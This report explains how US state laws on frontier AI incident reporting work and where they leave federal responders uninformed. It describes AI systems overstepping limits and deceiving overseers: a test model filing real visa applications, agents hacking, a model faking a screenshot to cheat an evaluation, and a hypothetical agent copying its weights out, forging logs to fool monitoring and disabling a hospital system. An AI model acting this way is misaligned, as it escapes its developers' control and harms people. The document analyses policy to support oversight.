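# How state critical safety incident reports on AI reach federal responders

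## The laws, the offices and the words they use

A critical safety incident report is a notice that the developer of a very large AI model must send to a state government after certain serious events, including some in which the developer loses control of the model. Three US states have enacted laws requiring these reports: California with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. Congress has not enacted a similar law, so federal agencies learn of an incident only if the state or someone else tells them. In this report, "state-first reporting" refers to this arrangement.

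As of December 2026, no one has a general duty to tell any federal office when a frontier AI system, one of the largest and most capable of its day, escapes its developer's control. California's law permits state officials to forward a report to the federal government but does not require them to. Developers sometimes report incidents voluntarily. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, told a test model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The practice copy failed to load, and the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August 2026. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

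Much of what the public knows about such events also came out through irregular channels. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI, says that information about recent months' incidents came from independent researchers, AI firms' own disclosures, companies that AI agents had breached, and government evaluators. GovAI takes this as a sign of important gaps in the existing reporting rules. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because reports under SB 53 are confidential and a state could hold one that the public never sees.

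### Three state laws

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is mainly a disclosure law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the biggest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model, and send the state periodic summaries of the risks from using their own models in-house. Every company above a computing threshold must report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. The act makes large developers liable for failing to report but sets no civil penalty for smaller companies that fail to do so. Only the state Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

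Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's SB 53. Like SB 53, it requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as the inspiration for the New York and Illinois frameworks.

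Illinois followed with SB 315 within a year of Newsom signing California's law. By 18 September 2026, CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) had listed Illinois beside New York as a state with a law similar to California's. SB 315 has the same basic design, in which the developer reports to a state office. California's law is the oldest of the three and the source of most of their shared vocabulary, so it makes sense to learn its definitions first.

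### Frontier models, catastrophic risk and loss of control

SB 53 defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on broad data, built for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A frontier developer is a company that has trained a frontier model or started to train one. Neither definition requires public release, so a report can cover a model that exists only on its developer's own computers. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

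Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. During the incident, the model must be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, and the definition excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity.

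California's SB 53 uses the phrase "loss of control" without defining it. The phrase ordinarily means that an AI system is acting in ways its developer or user cannot direct or stop. The act lists loss of control as one of four kinds of critical safety incident, each with its own conditions, and makes it reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury.

Federal agencies have since adopted a much wider term. In October 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary practices for handling incidents that arise while developers train and test AI agents. Their guidance uses the administration's preferred phrase for AI, "super intelligence". Hoefer explains that a "super intelligence control incident" in that guidance is one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed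 actions that compromise the controls its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. The visa applications look like such an incident, but they are not a reportable loss of control in California because nobody died or was hurt. An official in Sacramento and one in Washington could therefore describe the same event in nearly the same words and disagree on whether it belongs in a report.

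### Why an emergency office receives the reports

Under SB 53, the reports go to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Its usual work is coordinating the state's response to disasters such as wildfires, earthquakes and floods, and dealing with federal disaster officials when the state needs help. It also has responsibilities for homeland security and cybersecurity. Its California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC) hosts the web portal where developers file the reports.

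According to the act's findings, the state wants the reports so that public authorities can learn promptly of risks to public safety and respond to them. The findings give no reason for sending the reports to Cal OES. The most likely reasons are practical. Cal OES already handles emergencies and sensitive security information, has a cybersecurity centre and works with federal agencies, though none of this makes it a specialist in AI.

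The choice also came late, after two years of argument about how far California should go. Senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have gone well beyond incident reporting. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the final vote, it would have created a state Board of Frontier Models, required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model, and made them hire outside auditors. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He objected that rules aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, and he wanted regulation based on evidence about what AI systems could do. But he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

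After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Its final report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, appeared in June 2025 and recommended adverse-event reporting, which means collecting reports of harm after a product is in use. The group favoured mandatory reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users because it thought this combination would gather the most evidence. On 9 July 2025, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Wiener announced amendments to SB 53 that drew on the group's recommendations.

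That summer's version of the bill directed incident reports to the Attorney General. The text of 5 September gave the job to Cal OES, 24 days before Newsom signed. The Attorney General kept the power to sue, and shares with Cal OES the power to pass reports on. Other changes over the same months narrowed what a report would cover. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that legislators had:

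- cut back certain categories of critical safety incident to events that actually result in harm
- raised the revenue line for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million
- lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- replaced public disclosure of in-house risk assessments with confidential summaries to Cal OES.

The committee presented the changes as answers to opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry. Both accounts can be true. The first change on the list probably matters most for the reporting channel, because it removed near-misses and harmless escapes from some categories.

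The committee's analysis also shows that little of the late discussion concerned the federal government. If an incident poses an imminent threat to life, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within a day. The committee's reason was that law enforcement could respond quickly in ways Cal OES might not. Its commentary on sharing reports afterwards mentioned the Governor, state departments and the Legislature. The enacted text adds "the federal government" to that list. Cal OES may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards. A developer could then meet California's reporting requirement by following it, even if it required no report to the state. The committee thought this might become the basis of a national standard.

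This design has two purposes. The working group saw reports as a way to build knowledge, and Ziosi and colleagues likewise describe SB 53 as a means of generating evidence for later policy. The act's findings add a second purpose, responding to danger. Some delay and an optional handover to other agencies are tolerable when reports are meant to build knowledge, but much less so when emergency responders need them.

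### The missing federal duty

Some sectors have federal reporting rules. A 2022 law known as CIRCIA, for example, provides for critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents to CISA. No federal rule of this kind covers frontier AI developers as such. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an analysis of the US-China talks in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, no federal law or regulation requires companies that develop AI to report safety incidents to the government.

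In October 2026 the White House came close to claiming that AI companies were already required to report incidents. President Trump had just set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. After the visa applications came to light, the task force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays reporting by Axios, says the task force called this a national security duty and not a voluntary step, but mentions no way of checking compliance and no penalty for failing to report. The task force is not a regulator, and Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that its first formal meeting, on 15 October, discussed no new laws or rules. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that two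 days later Clayton cited the visa case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, so reporting was not yet mandatory.

Nothing in the following weeks changed this. On 12 November the task force's vice chair, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, was still describing progress towards national standards for developers' incident reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in late September commits them to internal controls and outside auditors but, according to Delo, does not require them to notify regulators and sets no deadline. The companies met officials again in early December, and iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) lists new commitments on internal teams, auditors and an oversight committee that is to meet by 31 January 2027, but none on incident reports.

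The AI Kill Switch Act, one of the bills on this subject in Congress, would send incident reports to the Department of Homeland Security, and it was still in committee on 26 November (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The task force has 120 days from its first meeting to make its recommendations, so they are due in mid-February 2027.

### The path of a report

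Until that changes, a report that starts in California has to pass through four steps to reach a federal responder.

1. Trigger. Something happens that fits one of the four legal definitions of a critical safety incident. The developer makes the first judgement on whether it fits, usually with information that nobody outside the company has.
2. Filing. The developer must report the incident to Cal OES. Members of the public may use the same mechanism, though Cal OES has to review only the developers' reports. If life is in imminent danger, the developer must also alert a suitable authority, which might be a federal one such as the FBI. This is the only point at which SB 53 could oblige a developer to contact a federal office.
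3. Transmission. Cal OES or the Attorney General may transmit the report to the federal government. "May" is the word in the statute, and before sending anything they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.
4. Federal intake. Some federal office has to receive the report, recognise what it is and get it to people who can act. SB 53 names no such office, and a state legislature could not have given one a duty to respond.

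## Which incidents must be reported

The California Legislature defined a critical safety incident as any of four kinds of event. The act numbers them but does not name them, so the labels here are for convenience.

1. Weight theft: unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing them or copying them out, that results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with the full set and enough computers can run the model.
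2. Catastrophic harm: harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
3. Loss of control: loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. Deception: a frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Weight theft, catastrophic harm and loss of control all require actual harm, but in very different amounts. SB 53 does not define "bodily injury" or set a minimum severity for it, whereas its definition of catastrophic risk refers to "serious injury". On a plain reading, one person's minor injury is enough to make weight theft or loss of control reportable. SB 53 sets no separate threshold for catastrophic harm, so the natural reading applies those in the definition of catastrophic risk, which are 50 deaths or serious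 injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena (2026) read it the same way in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

These thresholds leave gaps. An escaped model could do $900 million of damage, hurt nobody and fall outside all three categories. Deliberate misuse may also fall outside them. If a criminal directs a frontier model to attack a hospital and one patient is hurt, it is hard to call the event a loss of control, because the model did what its user wanted. But the developer arguably lost control when the criminal got past its safeguards. The act does not define "loss of control", so a developer could defend either interpretation.

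### The elements of deception

Deception is the only category that can apply before any harm has occurred. An event must meet all five of its elements.

- The model uses deceptive techniques. Forging a log entry would presumably count. Using a network connection that an engineer left open might not. Arnold and Llerena point out that deception is notoriously hard to define, especially if it depends on an AI agent's intentions.
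- It uses them against its own developer. A model that deceives a customer, or another company that runs it, does not meet this element.
- It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Lying about the quality of its work is not enough.
- The deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Developers set traps to find out whether a model will deceive them, and a model that falls into one has not caused an incident. The exception covers only tests designed for this purpose, so a model that unexpectedly deceives its developer during a test of its hacking skills could still meet the element.
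- The manner of the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The act gives no baseline for measuring the increase. Arnold and Llerena expect this to be the hardest element to satisfy.

One example shows how much falls outside the reporting requirements. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, asked a model to update a web app, and the model instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. Although the model cheated, the episode would probably not be reportable, because the model deceived an outside evaluator and was avoiding work rather than a safety control.

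### New York and Illinois

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) describe the four kinds of incident in identical words, differing only in capitalization and punctuation. Their definitions of catastrophic risk also match, except for how the numbers are written.

New York's legislature first passed a broader duty to report "safety incidents", which included events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* gives the example of a model autonomously doing something its user had not requested. The National Law Review also lists the escape of model weights and critical failures of technical controls. Before the law took effect, the legislature replaced this text with California's list. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls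 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final version, confirms the four-part definition.

New York's law applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The three states also start counting toward the reporting deadline at different moments.

### One escape with two endings

Suppose a developer is testing an agent, a program built on a frontier model that can carry out tasks on computers by itself. The agent copies itself, including the model's weights, to servers it has rented outside the company, and runs there for three days before engineers find it and shut it down. In version A, nobody gets hurt. In version B, the agent also disables a hospital's computer system, and a patient is injured because nurses cannot see her medication record.

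Version A involves an exfiltration of model weights and what most people would call a loss of control, but neither category applies because no death or injury resulted. Catastrophic harm does not apply either. The definition of catastrophic risk includes evading a developer's control, but the agent's three days on rented servers did not cause the harm the definition describes. Even if the agent paid for the servers with stolen money, the loss would be far below $1 billion.

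That leaves deception. If the agent left through an open connection and made no effort to hide, there is little deception to report. If it forged its activity logs so that the monitoring system showed it as idle, it deceived its developer to defeat monitoring. The developer would then check whether the test was designed to provoke this behaviour. If the agent was only supposed to be repairing software, the developer would also have to decide whether its conduct demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer could say that three harmless days demonstrate no such increase. An official might reply that escaping and hiding are much of what a model would have to do before it could cause a catastrophe. Both arguments are reasonable, but the developer decides first. Version A is therefore probably not reportable, and is a close call only if the agent concealed what it was doing.

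Version B is much easier. The developer lost control of a frontier model, and a patient suffered a bodily injury as a result. The definition doesn't require the loss of control to be the only cause, so the incident qualifies even if the hospital should have had paper records. Weight theft probably applies too, since the stolen copy did the damage. Catastrophic harm does not, because one injured patient is far below the threshold. The attack on the hospital would also make it easier to show increased catastrophic risk under the deception category, though the developer must report whether or not the model deceived anyone.

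The agent has the same abilities in both versions, and the developer made the same mistake in containing it. Even an attack on the hospital would not be enough by itself. If the system went down on a quiet night and no patient was harmed, the developer would be in the same position as in version A.

The agent might have moved only its own program to the rented servers and kept calling the model over the network. In that case, the weights would never have left the company, so the incident would not count as weight theft. Version B would still count as loss of control.

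### Who decides, and when the clock starts

The developer decides whether an incident qualifies, using its own logs and staff. If it files a report, it must explain why the incident qualifies. The act's reporting provisions do not give Cal OES power to investigate an incident or order a company to file.

Reports from the public are one check on the company's judgement. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority that they have reasonable cause to believe the company has violated the act. Such an employee could go straight to a federal office if they think the company wrongly failed to report an incident. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that late amendments removed contractors from this protection. This leaves out outside testers and auditors, who may be the first to notice a problem.

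California requires a report within 15 days of "discovering" an incident but does not define the word. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises company lawyers to decide in advance what it means. The possible discovery dates can be weeks apart. In version B, an automated alert might arrive on Monday and engineers might confirm the escape on Thursday, but the hospital might take another three weeks to trace its failure to the agent. The natural reading is that the 15 days begin when the developer learns about the patient, because until then it has discovered an escape but not a critical safety incident.

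Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they learn enough facts to support a reasonable belief that it occurred, so a company cannot delay the deadline by putting off its own conclusion. New York also allows 72 hours, starting from either the developer's determination or its reasonable belief, but does not specify which governs if they fall on different days. In both states, as in California, the developer would still have to know about the injury in version B.

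None of the three tests covers an incident that the developer should have noticed but didn't. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they identify incidents, but they choose how closely to monitor. A company that monitors poorly will find fewer incidents to report. OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

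### Lawful federal activity

According to the Assembly committee, excluding lawful federal activity from "catastrophic risk" was one of the late changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns. The exclusion affects only the catastrophic harm and deception categories, because only those depend on the term.

If a federal military command lawfully used a frontier model in a cyber operation that did $2 billion of damage, the damage would not be catastrophic harm under SB 53, and the model's developer would not have to report it as such. A developer deciding whether a model's deception showed increased catastrophic risk would also leave out the risk from the federal operation.

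The reporting rule is different for weight theft and loss of control. If a model working for a federal agency escapes and someone gets hurt, the developer still has to report it, even if the agency was using the model lawfully. It is also doubtful that a runaway agent's actions count as government activity, since no official chose them. In practice, the developer may never find out about the incident, especially if the model runs on a classified network.

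The exclusion probably makes little difference to what the federal government as a whole knows, because an agency usually knows about its own operations. But the agency that used the model may not be the one that would respond to an emergency, and the exclusion removes one way for the responding agency to find out about an incident.

### Arguments about a narrow trigger

A narrow trigger keeps the number of reports down. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest evaluation tasks. If every attempt counted as an incident, a state emergency office with no special expertise in AI would have to pick out the dangerous ones from a large number of reports. Injury is also easier to recognise than deception, so a developer can usually tell whether an injury requirement is met.

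Industry groups have also argued that reporting takes effort away from fixing the problem. TechNet, a technology trade association, said that a company may notice an irregularity while still working out whether it has a reportable incident, and that strict deadlines encourage it to concentrate on paperwork. TechNet and two other business groups said in their joint letter on SB 53 that even 15 days might not be long enough to establish the facts. The groups also worried that hackers or foreign adversaries could obtain sensitive information that developers send to the state, a risk that fewer reports would reduce.

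Data-breach laws and criminal investigations already deal with many break-ins, so a state AI report on each one would add little. This is a good reason to leave out ordinary hacking, but a weaker reason to leave out stolen model weights, because breach notices are mainly about personal data and CIRCIA does not cover frontier developers as such. Someone could steal a complete frontier model without triggering a breach notice or a CIRCIA report.

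The main objection to a narrow trigger is that responders learn of an incident only after it has caused harm. In version A, once the engineers had found the agent, federal investigators could have helped look for other copies of it, but the developer had no clear duty to tell anyone. In version B the duty is clear, but the hospital's system has already failed.

Arnold and Llerena add that reports of mass casualties would give officials little new information. They also see the law as circular. Reports are meant to bring to light information such as whether an event involved deception or increased catastrophic risk, but the law makes those findings a condition of reporting, and a developer may need a full investigation to establish them. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even without harm. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue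 AI hacks*, writes that Wiener called it a mistake that SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 hack by OpenAI's agents.

A wider reporting duty need not be a large burden. SB 53 requires a report to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. Arnold and Llerena argue that developers could file reports this brief on many more events, most of them on a relaxed schedule. Their proposal answers much of the complaint about deadlines but does less about the number of reports, because their suggested test includes "unexpected" information, and developers could interpret that word as freely as "deceptive".

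The false-alarm argument seems much stronger against reporting all deception than against reporting escapes. Models may cheat on tests every day, but an agent running on servers outside its developer's control should be rare and fairly easy to confirm. A law could require reports of escapes without requiring one each time a model cheats on a test.

### SB 833, a wider proposal

California legislators did consider a much wider trigger. SB 833, by Senator Jerry McNerney, dealt with AI in critical infrastructure such as transport, energy and communications. An earlier version, which CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) reproduces, required reports to Cal OES when an AI system in critical infrastructure caused or contributed to any of seven things:

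- a death
- a serious injury needing medical treatment
- significant disruption lasting more than an hour
- a compromise of sensitive data affecting more than 100 people
- a financial loss above $50,000
- a system failure that people had to step in to fix or to stop from causing harm
- a failure that could reasonably lead to mass casualties or widespread infrastructure failure.

The last two could apply before any harm occurred. Deadlines ranged from four hours for an ongoing urgent threat to 14 days for less serious events. They ran from the first business day when the operator knew of the event or, with reasonable diligence, should have known. The penalty was at most $500 for each week without a report.

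SB 833 would not have filled every gap in SB 53. It probably would not have covered Version A, because an agent on rented servers is not operating in critical infrastructure. The bill would have best suited a case where an AI system inside a power grid failed for two hours without hurting anyone, which SB 53 would normally not cover.

The reporting system was removed from the bill, and industry had opposed it, but the evidence that the opposition led to the removal is incomplete. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, attributes the removal to "concerns", including possible conflicts with related bills, but does not identify whose concerns they were or name the bills. SB 53 is a likely candidate, since Wiener had announced its expansion a week before the hearing.

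According to the same analysis, opponents led by TechNet objected to the vague triggers, the "should have known" standard and the state's power to publish information about individual events. The committee thought removing the reporting system had dealt with the opponents' main concern, so industry pressure was probably part of the reason for the removal, along with the overlap with other bills. The rest of SB 833, which would have required human oversight of AI that state agencies use in critical infrastructure, stalled when a committee held the bill on 13 August 2026.

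## What developers file, with whom and how fast

A developer that decides an incident qualifies under SB 53 owes California only a short report. The enacted text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. It lists four items for the report:

1. the date of the incident
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
3. a "short and plain statement" describing it
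4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to file through an online portal that Cal-CSIC hosts. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the portal's public page, lists two kinds of submission, incident reports and internal-use summaries. Members of the public use the same link as developers. Submissions are confidential, and SB 53 exempts them from the California Public Records Act.

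Cal OES must review every incident report from a developer, but the act sets no deadline for the review and does not specify what should follow it. Cal OES can choose whether to review reports from the public. In version B of the earlier example, where an escaped agent disables a hospital's computer system and a patient is injured, a hospital technician who traced the failure to the agent could file a report that same evening, and nobody would have to read it. Some discretion is sensible, because an open web form will attract complaints unrelated to frontier models, but outsiders discovered several of the 2026 incidents.

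SB 53 allows a developer that learns more after filing to amend its report, but does not require it to. Suppose the developer reports on the tenth day that it has shut down the agent, and on the twentieth day it finds a second copy running on another company's servers. The developer does not have to correct its report unless the second copy has caused a new qualifying incident.

The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A contract for classified work might forbid the developer to describe an incident to state officials. Cal OES might then not learn of an incident that the federal agency knows about.

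### What a responder would still need to know

A complete filing for version B could consist of only four sentences: "The incident happened on 4 March. It qualifies because the developer lost control of a frontier model and a person was injured. An agent left its test environment and disabled a hospital's computers, injuring a patient. The incident involved internal use."

That covers all four items, but an emergency responder could do very little with it. The items do not include:

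- The model's capabilities. Someone hunting for an escaped agent needs to know whether it can break into other networks or copy itself again. For a released model, the developer's published transparency report may help. An unreleased model may have no such report.
- The affected systems. The sample filing does not identify the hospital, the company that rented out the servers or the network addresses the agent used.
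- Whether the event is continuing. A date records when something happened, and a reader could easily assume that it is over.
- A contact. A responder needs the name and number of an engineer who can answer questions at night.

The four items do not include the developer's or the model's name. A company would presumably identify itself, and a careful one would add much of the missing information to its description. Cal OES's public page does not list the portal's questions, so the form may ask for more than the statutory minimum. It is less clear that a developer would have to answer the extra questions. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that SB 53, unlike New York's law, does not give the responsible agency broad power to make rules.

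A company can complete a short form while its engineers are still investigating, and adding many technical questions would strengthen the industry's complaint that reporting takes people away from the response. But a phone number and a yes-or-no answer on whether the incident is over would take a developer almost no time to provide, and they are probably the two items missing from the list that would help a responder most.

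### The 24-hour rule

SB 53 has a separate rule for emergencies. A developer that discovers that a critical safety incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury must, within 24 hours, tell an authority suited to the kind of incident. The authority can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction, including a federal one, and need not be Cal OES.

National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* both wrongly describe the rule as a shorter deadline for reporting to Cal OES. A developer that relied on either could submit a web form when it should have called the police or the FBI.

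The 24-hour rule applies only once an event meets the definition of a critical safety incident. Weight theft and loss of control count only if someone is killed or injured, and the threshold for catastrophic harm is far higher. The Institute for Law & AI reaches the same conclusion about what employees can report. Except in cases of deception, harm must already have happened and more must be imminent. So the developer probably has no duty to notify anyone while version B's agent is inside the hospital's network and no patient has been hurt, even if the developer can see what the agent is doing.

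The disclosure has no required contents, because the four items apply only to reports made through Cal OES's mechanism. A phone call would be enough and is probably the best choice in an emergency. But SB 53 does not require the agency that takes the call to tell Cal OES or any other responder. The wording also leaves some doubt about which agencies qualify. The authority must be appropriate "and as required by law", and a developer could argue that this phrase limits its duty to disclosures that another law already requires.

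SB 53 is better read as requiring both the call and the written report. A developer might argue that the call replaces the report, because the act makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour rule. But a city police department has no role in SB 53, and Cal OES could not review incidents or compile its annual report on them if developers told only the police. Illinois's law leaves out the words "subject to", and the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), treats the 24-hour notice there as a separate duty.

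### Who gets the first call in version B

Suppose the hospital's records are still unavailable when the developer learns that its agent has injured a patient. Other patients are at risk, so the 24 hours begin. The developer could choose among several authorities:

- The local police have jurisdiction where the patient was hurt, but they may have little ability to trace an agent across rented servers.
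- The FBI investigates computer intrusions and can work across state lines. A company with experienced security lawyers would probably call it first.
- Cal OES is a public safety agency with a cybersecurity centre. If the hospital is in California, telling Cal OES might satisfy the rule, and no federal office would hear from the developer. If the hospital is in Ohio, it is hard to see what jurisdiction Cal OES would have.

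The hospital might well call someone before the developer does. It could tell the police that its computers had failed, but it would not know that an AI agent was responsible or that copies might be running elsewhere. Only the developer has that information, and the 24-hour rule does not explicitly require the developer to pass it on.

The emergency could also be over before the developer learns about the patient. In the earlier timeline, the hospital traces its failure to the agent 24 days after the developer's first alert. By then the records are back and nobody is in imminent danger. The developer owes Cal OES an ordinary report within 15 days of learning about the patient, so the report could arrive 39 days after the first alert without being late.

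### Internal-use summaries

Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models in-house. The summaries are due every three months unless a developer sets another reasonable schedule by telling Cal OES in writing. Cal OES must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

These summaries are the only regular information the state receives about models that nobody outside the company can use. The state might also learn something from them about version A, in which the agent escapes and nobody is hurt. The escape itself is probably not reportable, but if it led the developer to reassess the risk of its internal testing, the developer would have to summarise the new assessment.

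The summary is a weak substitute for an incident report because it could arrive three months after the escape, and the act does not require it to mention any particular event. It also has to cover only assessments the company has made. A large developer's published framework must describe how it assesses internal-use risk, but the company has considerable freedom to decide how often to do so. A federal office might not see the summaries either, since SB 53's provision on sharing reports with the federal government does not mention them.

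### Employees who go to a federal office

An employee can sometimes take information to a federal authority without waiting for the company or the state. SB 53 added protections to California's Labor Code for "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company that the developer has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe this, but do not have to be right.

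The danger provision matters most in version A. Suppose an engineer on the safety team thinks her company is underrating the escape. The company has probably broken no reporting rule, so she cannot rely on the protection for reporting violations. The danger provision would still protect her if she warned a federal authority and reasonably believed that the company's work posed the necessary danger, even though her employer has no duty to give that warning. That standard is hard to apply quickly, because she would have to judge whether the danger is on the scale of a catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI worries that the uncertainty will discourage people from coming forward.

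Employees outside the covered group have narrower protection. An older law, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects any employee who tells a government or law enforcement agency about a suspected violation of the law, including a violation of SB 53. It does not protect them for reporting a danger that breaks no law, so an accountant who reported version A would take more of a risk than the safety engineer.

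The boundary between the two groups is uncertain. For this purpose, the Labor Code defines weight theft more widely than the reporting rules do, because it includes theft that only damages property and covers foundation models below the frontier threshold. The Institute suggests that "covered employee" might therefore include people who work on information security. The wider definition affects who is protected but does not add to what the company must report.

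SB 53 does not define "federal authority". The Institute thinks the phrase reads broadly but might not cover members of Congress. It also found no requirement that outside authorities keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. If a company retaliates, the state can fine it up to $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a large developer. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat, because a court can order the company to stop. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must also prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

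### Penalties

Only large frontier developers face penalties under SB 53 for failing to report, of up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. A company just above the $500 million annual revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty for one violation would be less than a day's revenue. Damage to its reputation would probably matter more.

In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. On that count, xAI owed California the same incident reports as OpenAI but faced no SB 53 penalty for not filing them. xAI may now qualify as large, because revenues change and the law includes those of affiliated companies. The Labor Code protects a covered employee of a small developer who reports a violation, even though the state cannot fine the company for that violation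 under SB 53.

### New York and Illinois

From 1 January 2027, developers will have to report to New York and Illinois as well. New York's reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only definite incidents, while the legislature's version set a 72-hour deadline. The final law keeps the 72-hour deadline.

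The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires the same four items as California. The New York State Senate's *Section 1429 Rulemaking authority* (2026) lets New York's office write rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after an incident. The office could use this power to require reports to identify the affected systems or the current status of an escape, which the four items omit.

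New York also collects contact details in advance. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires each large developer to name three contacts, including a primary contact responsible for inquiries from the office "or other governmental entities". That wording should include federal agencies. Operating without a current disclosure statement can cost a company $1,000 a day.

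In Illinois, the developer must report to the state Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The Illinois text is slightly inconsistent, because the state's reporting form must include all four of California's items but the developer's duty lists only three, leaving out internal use. Each large developer must also provide three named contacts. Illinois's protection for employees also covers disclosures to the emergency agency, whereas California's danger provision does not include Cal OES.

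The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) notes, but New York's general whistleblower law provides some. According to the Institute for Law & AI, that law is broader than California's general law, covering contractors and some dangers that break no law.

New York and Illinois both allow a higher penalty for repeat violations than California does. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), only large frontier developers face a penalty for failing to report, and Illinois has the same limit.

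| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, plus the Attorney General |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
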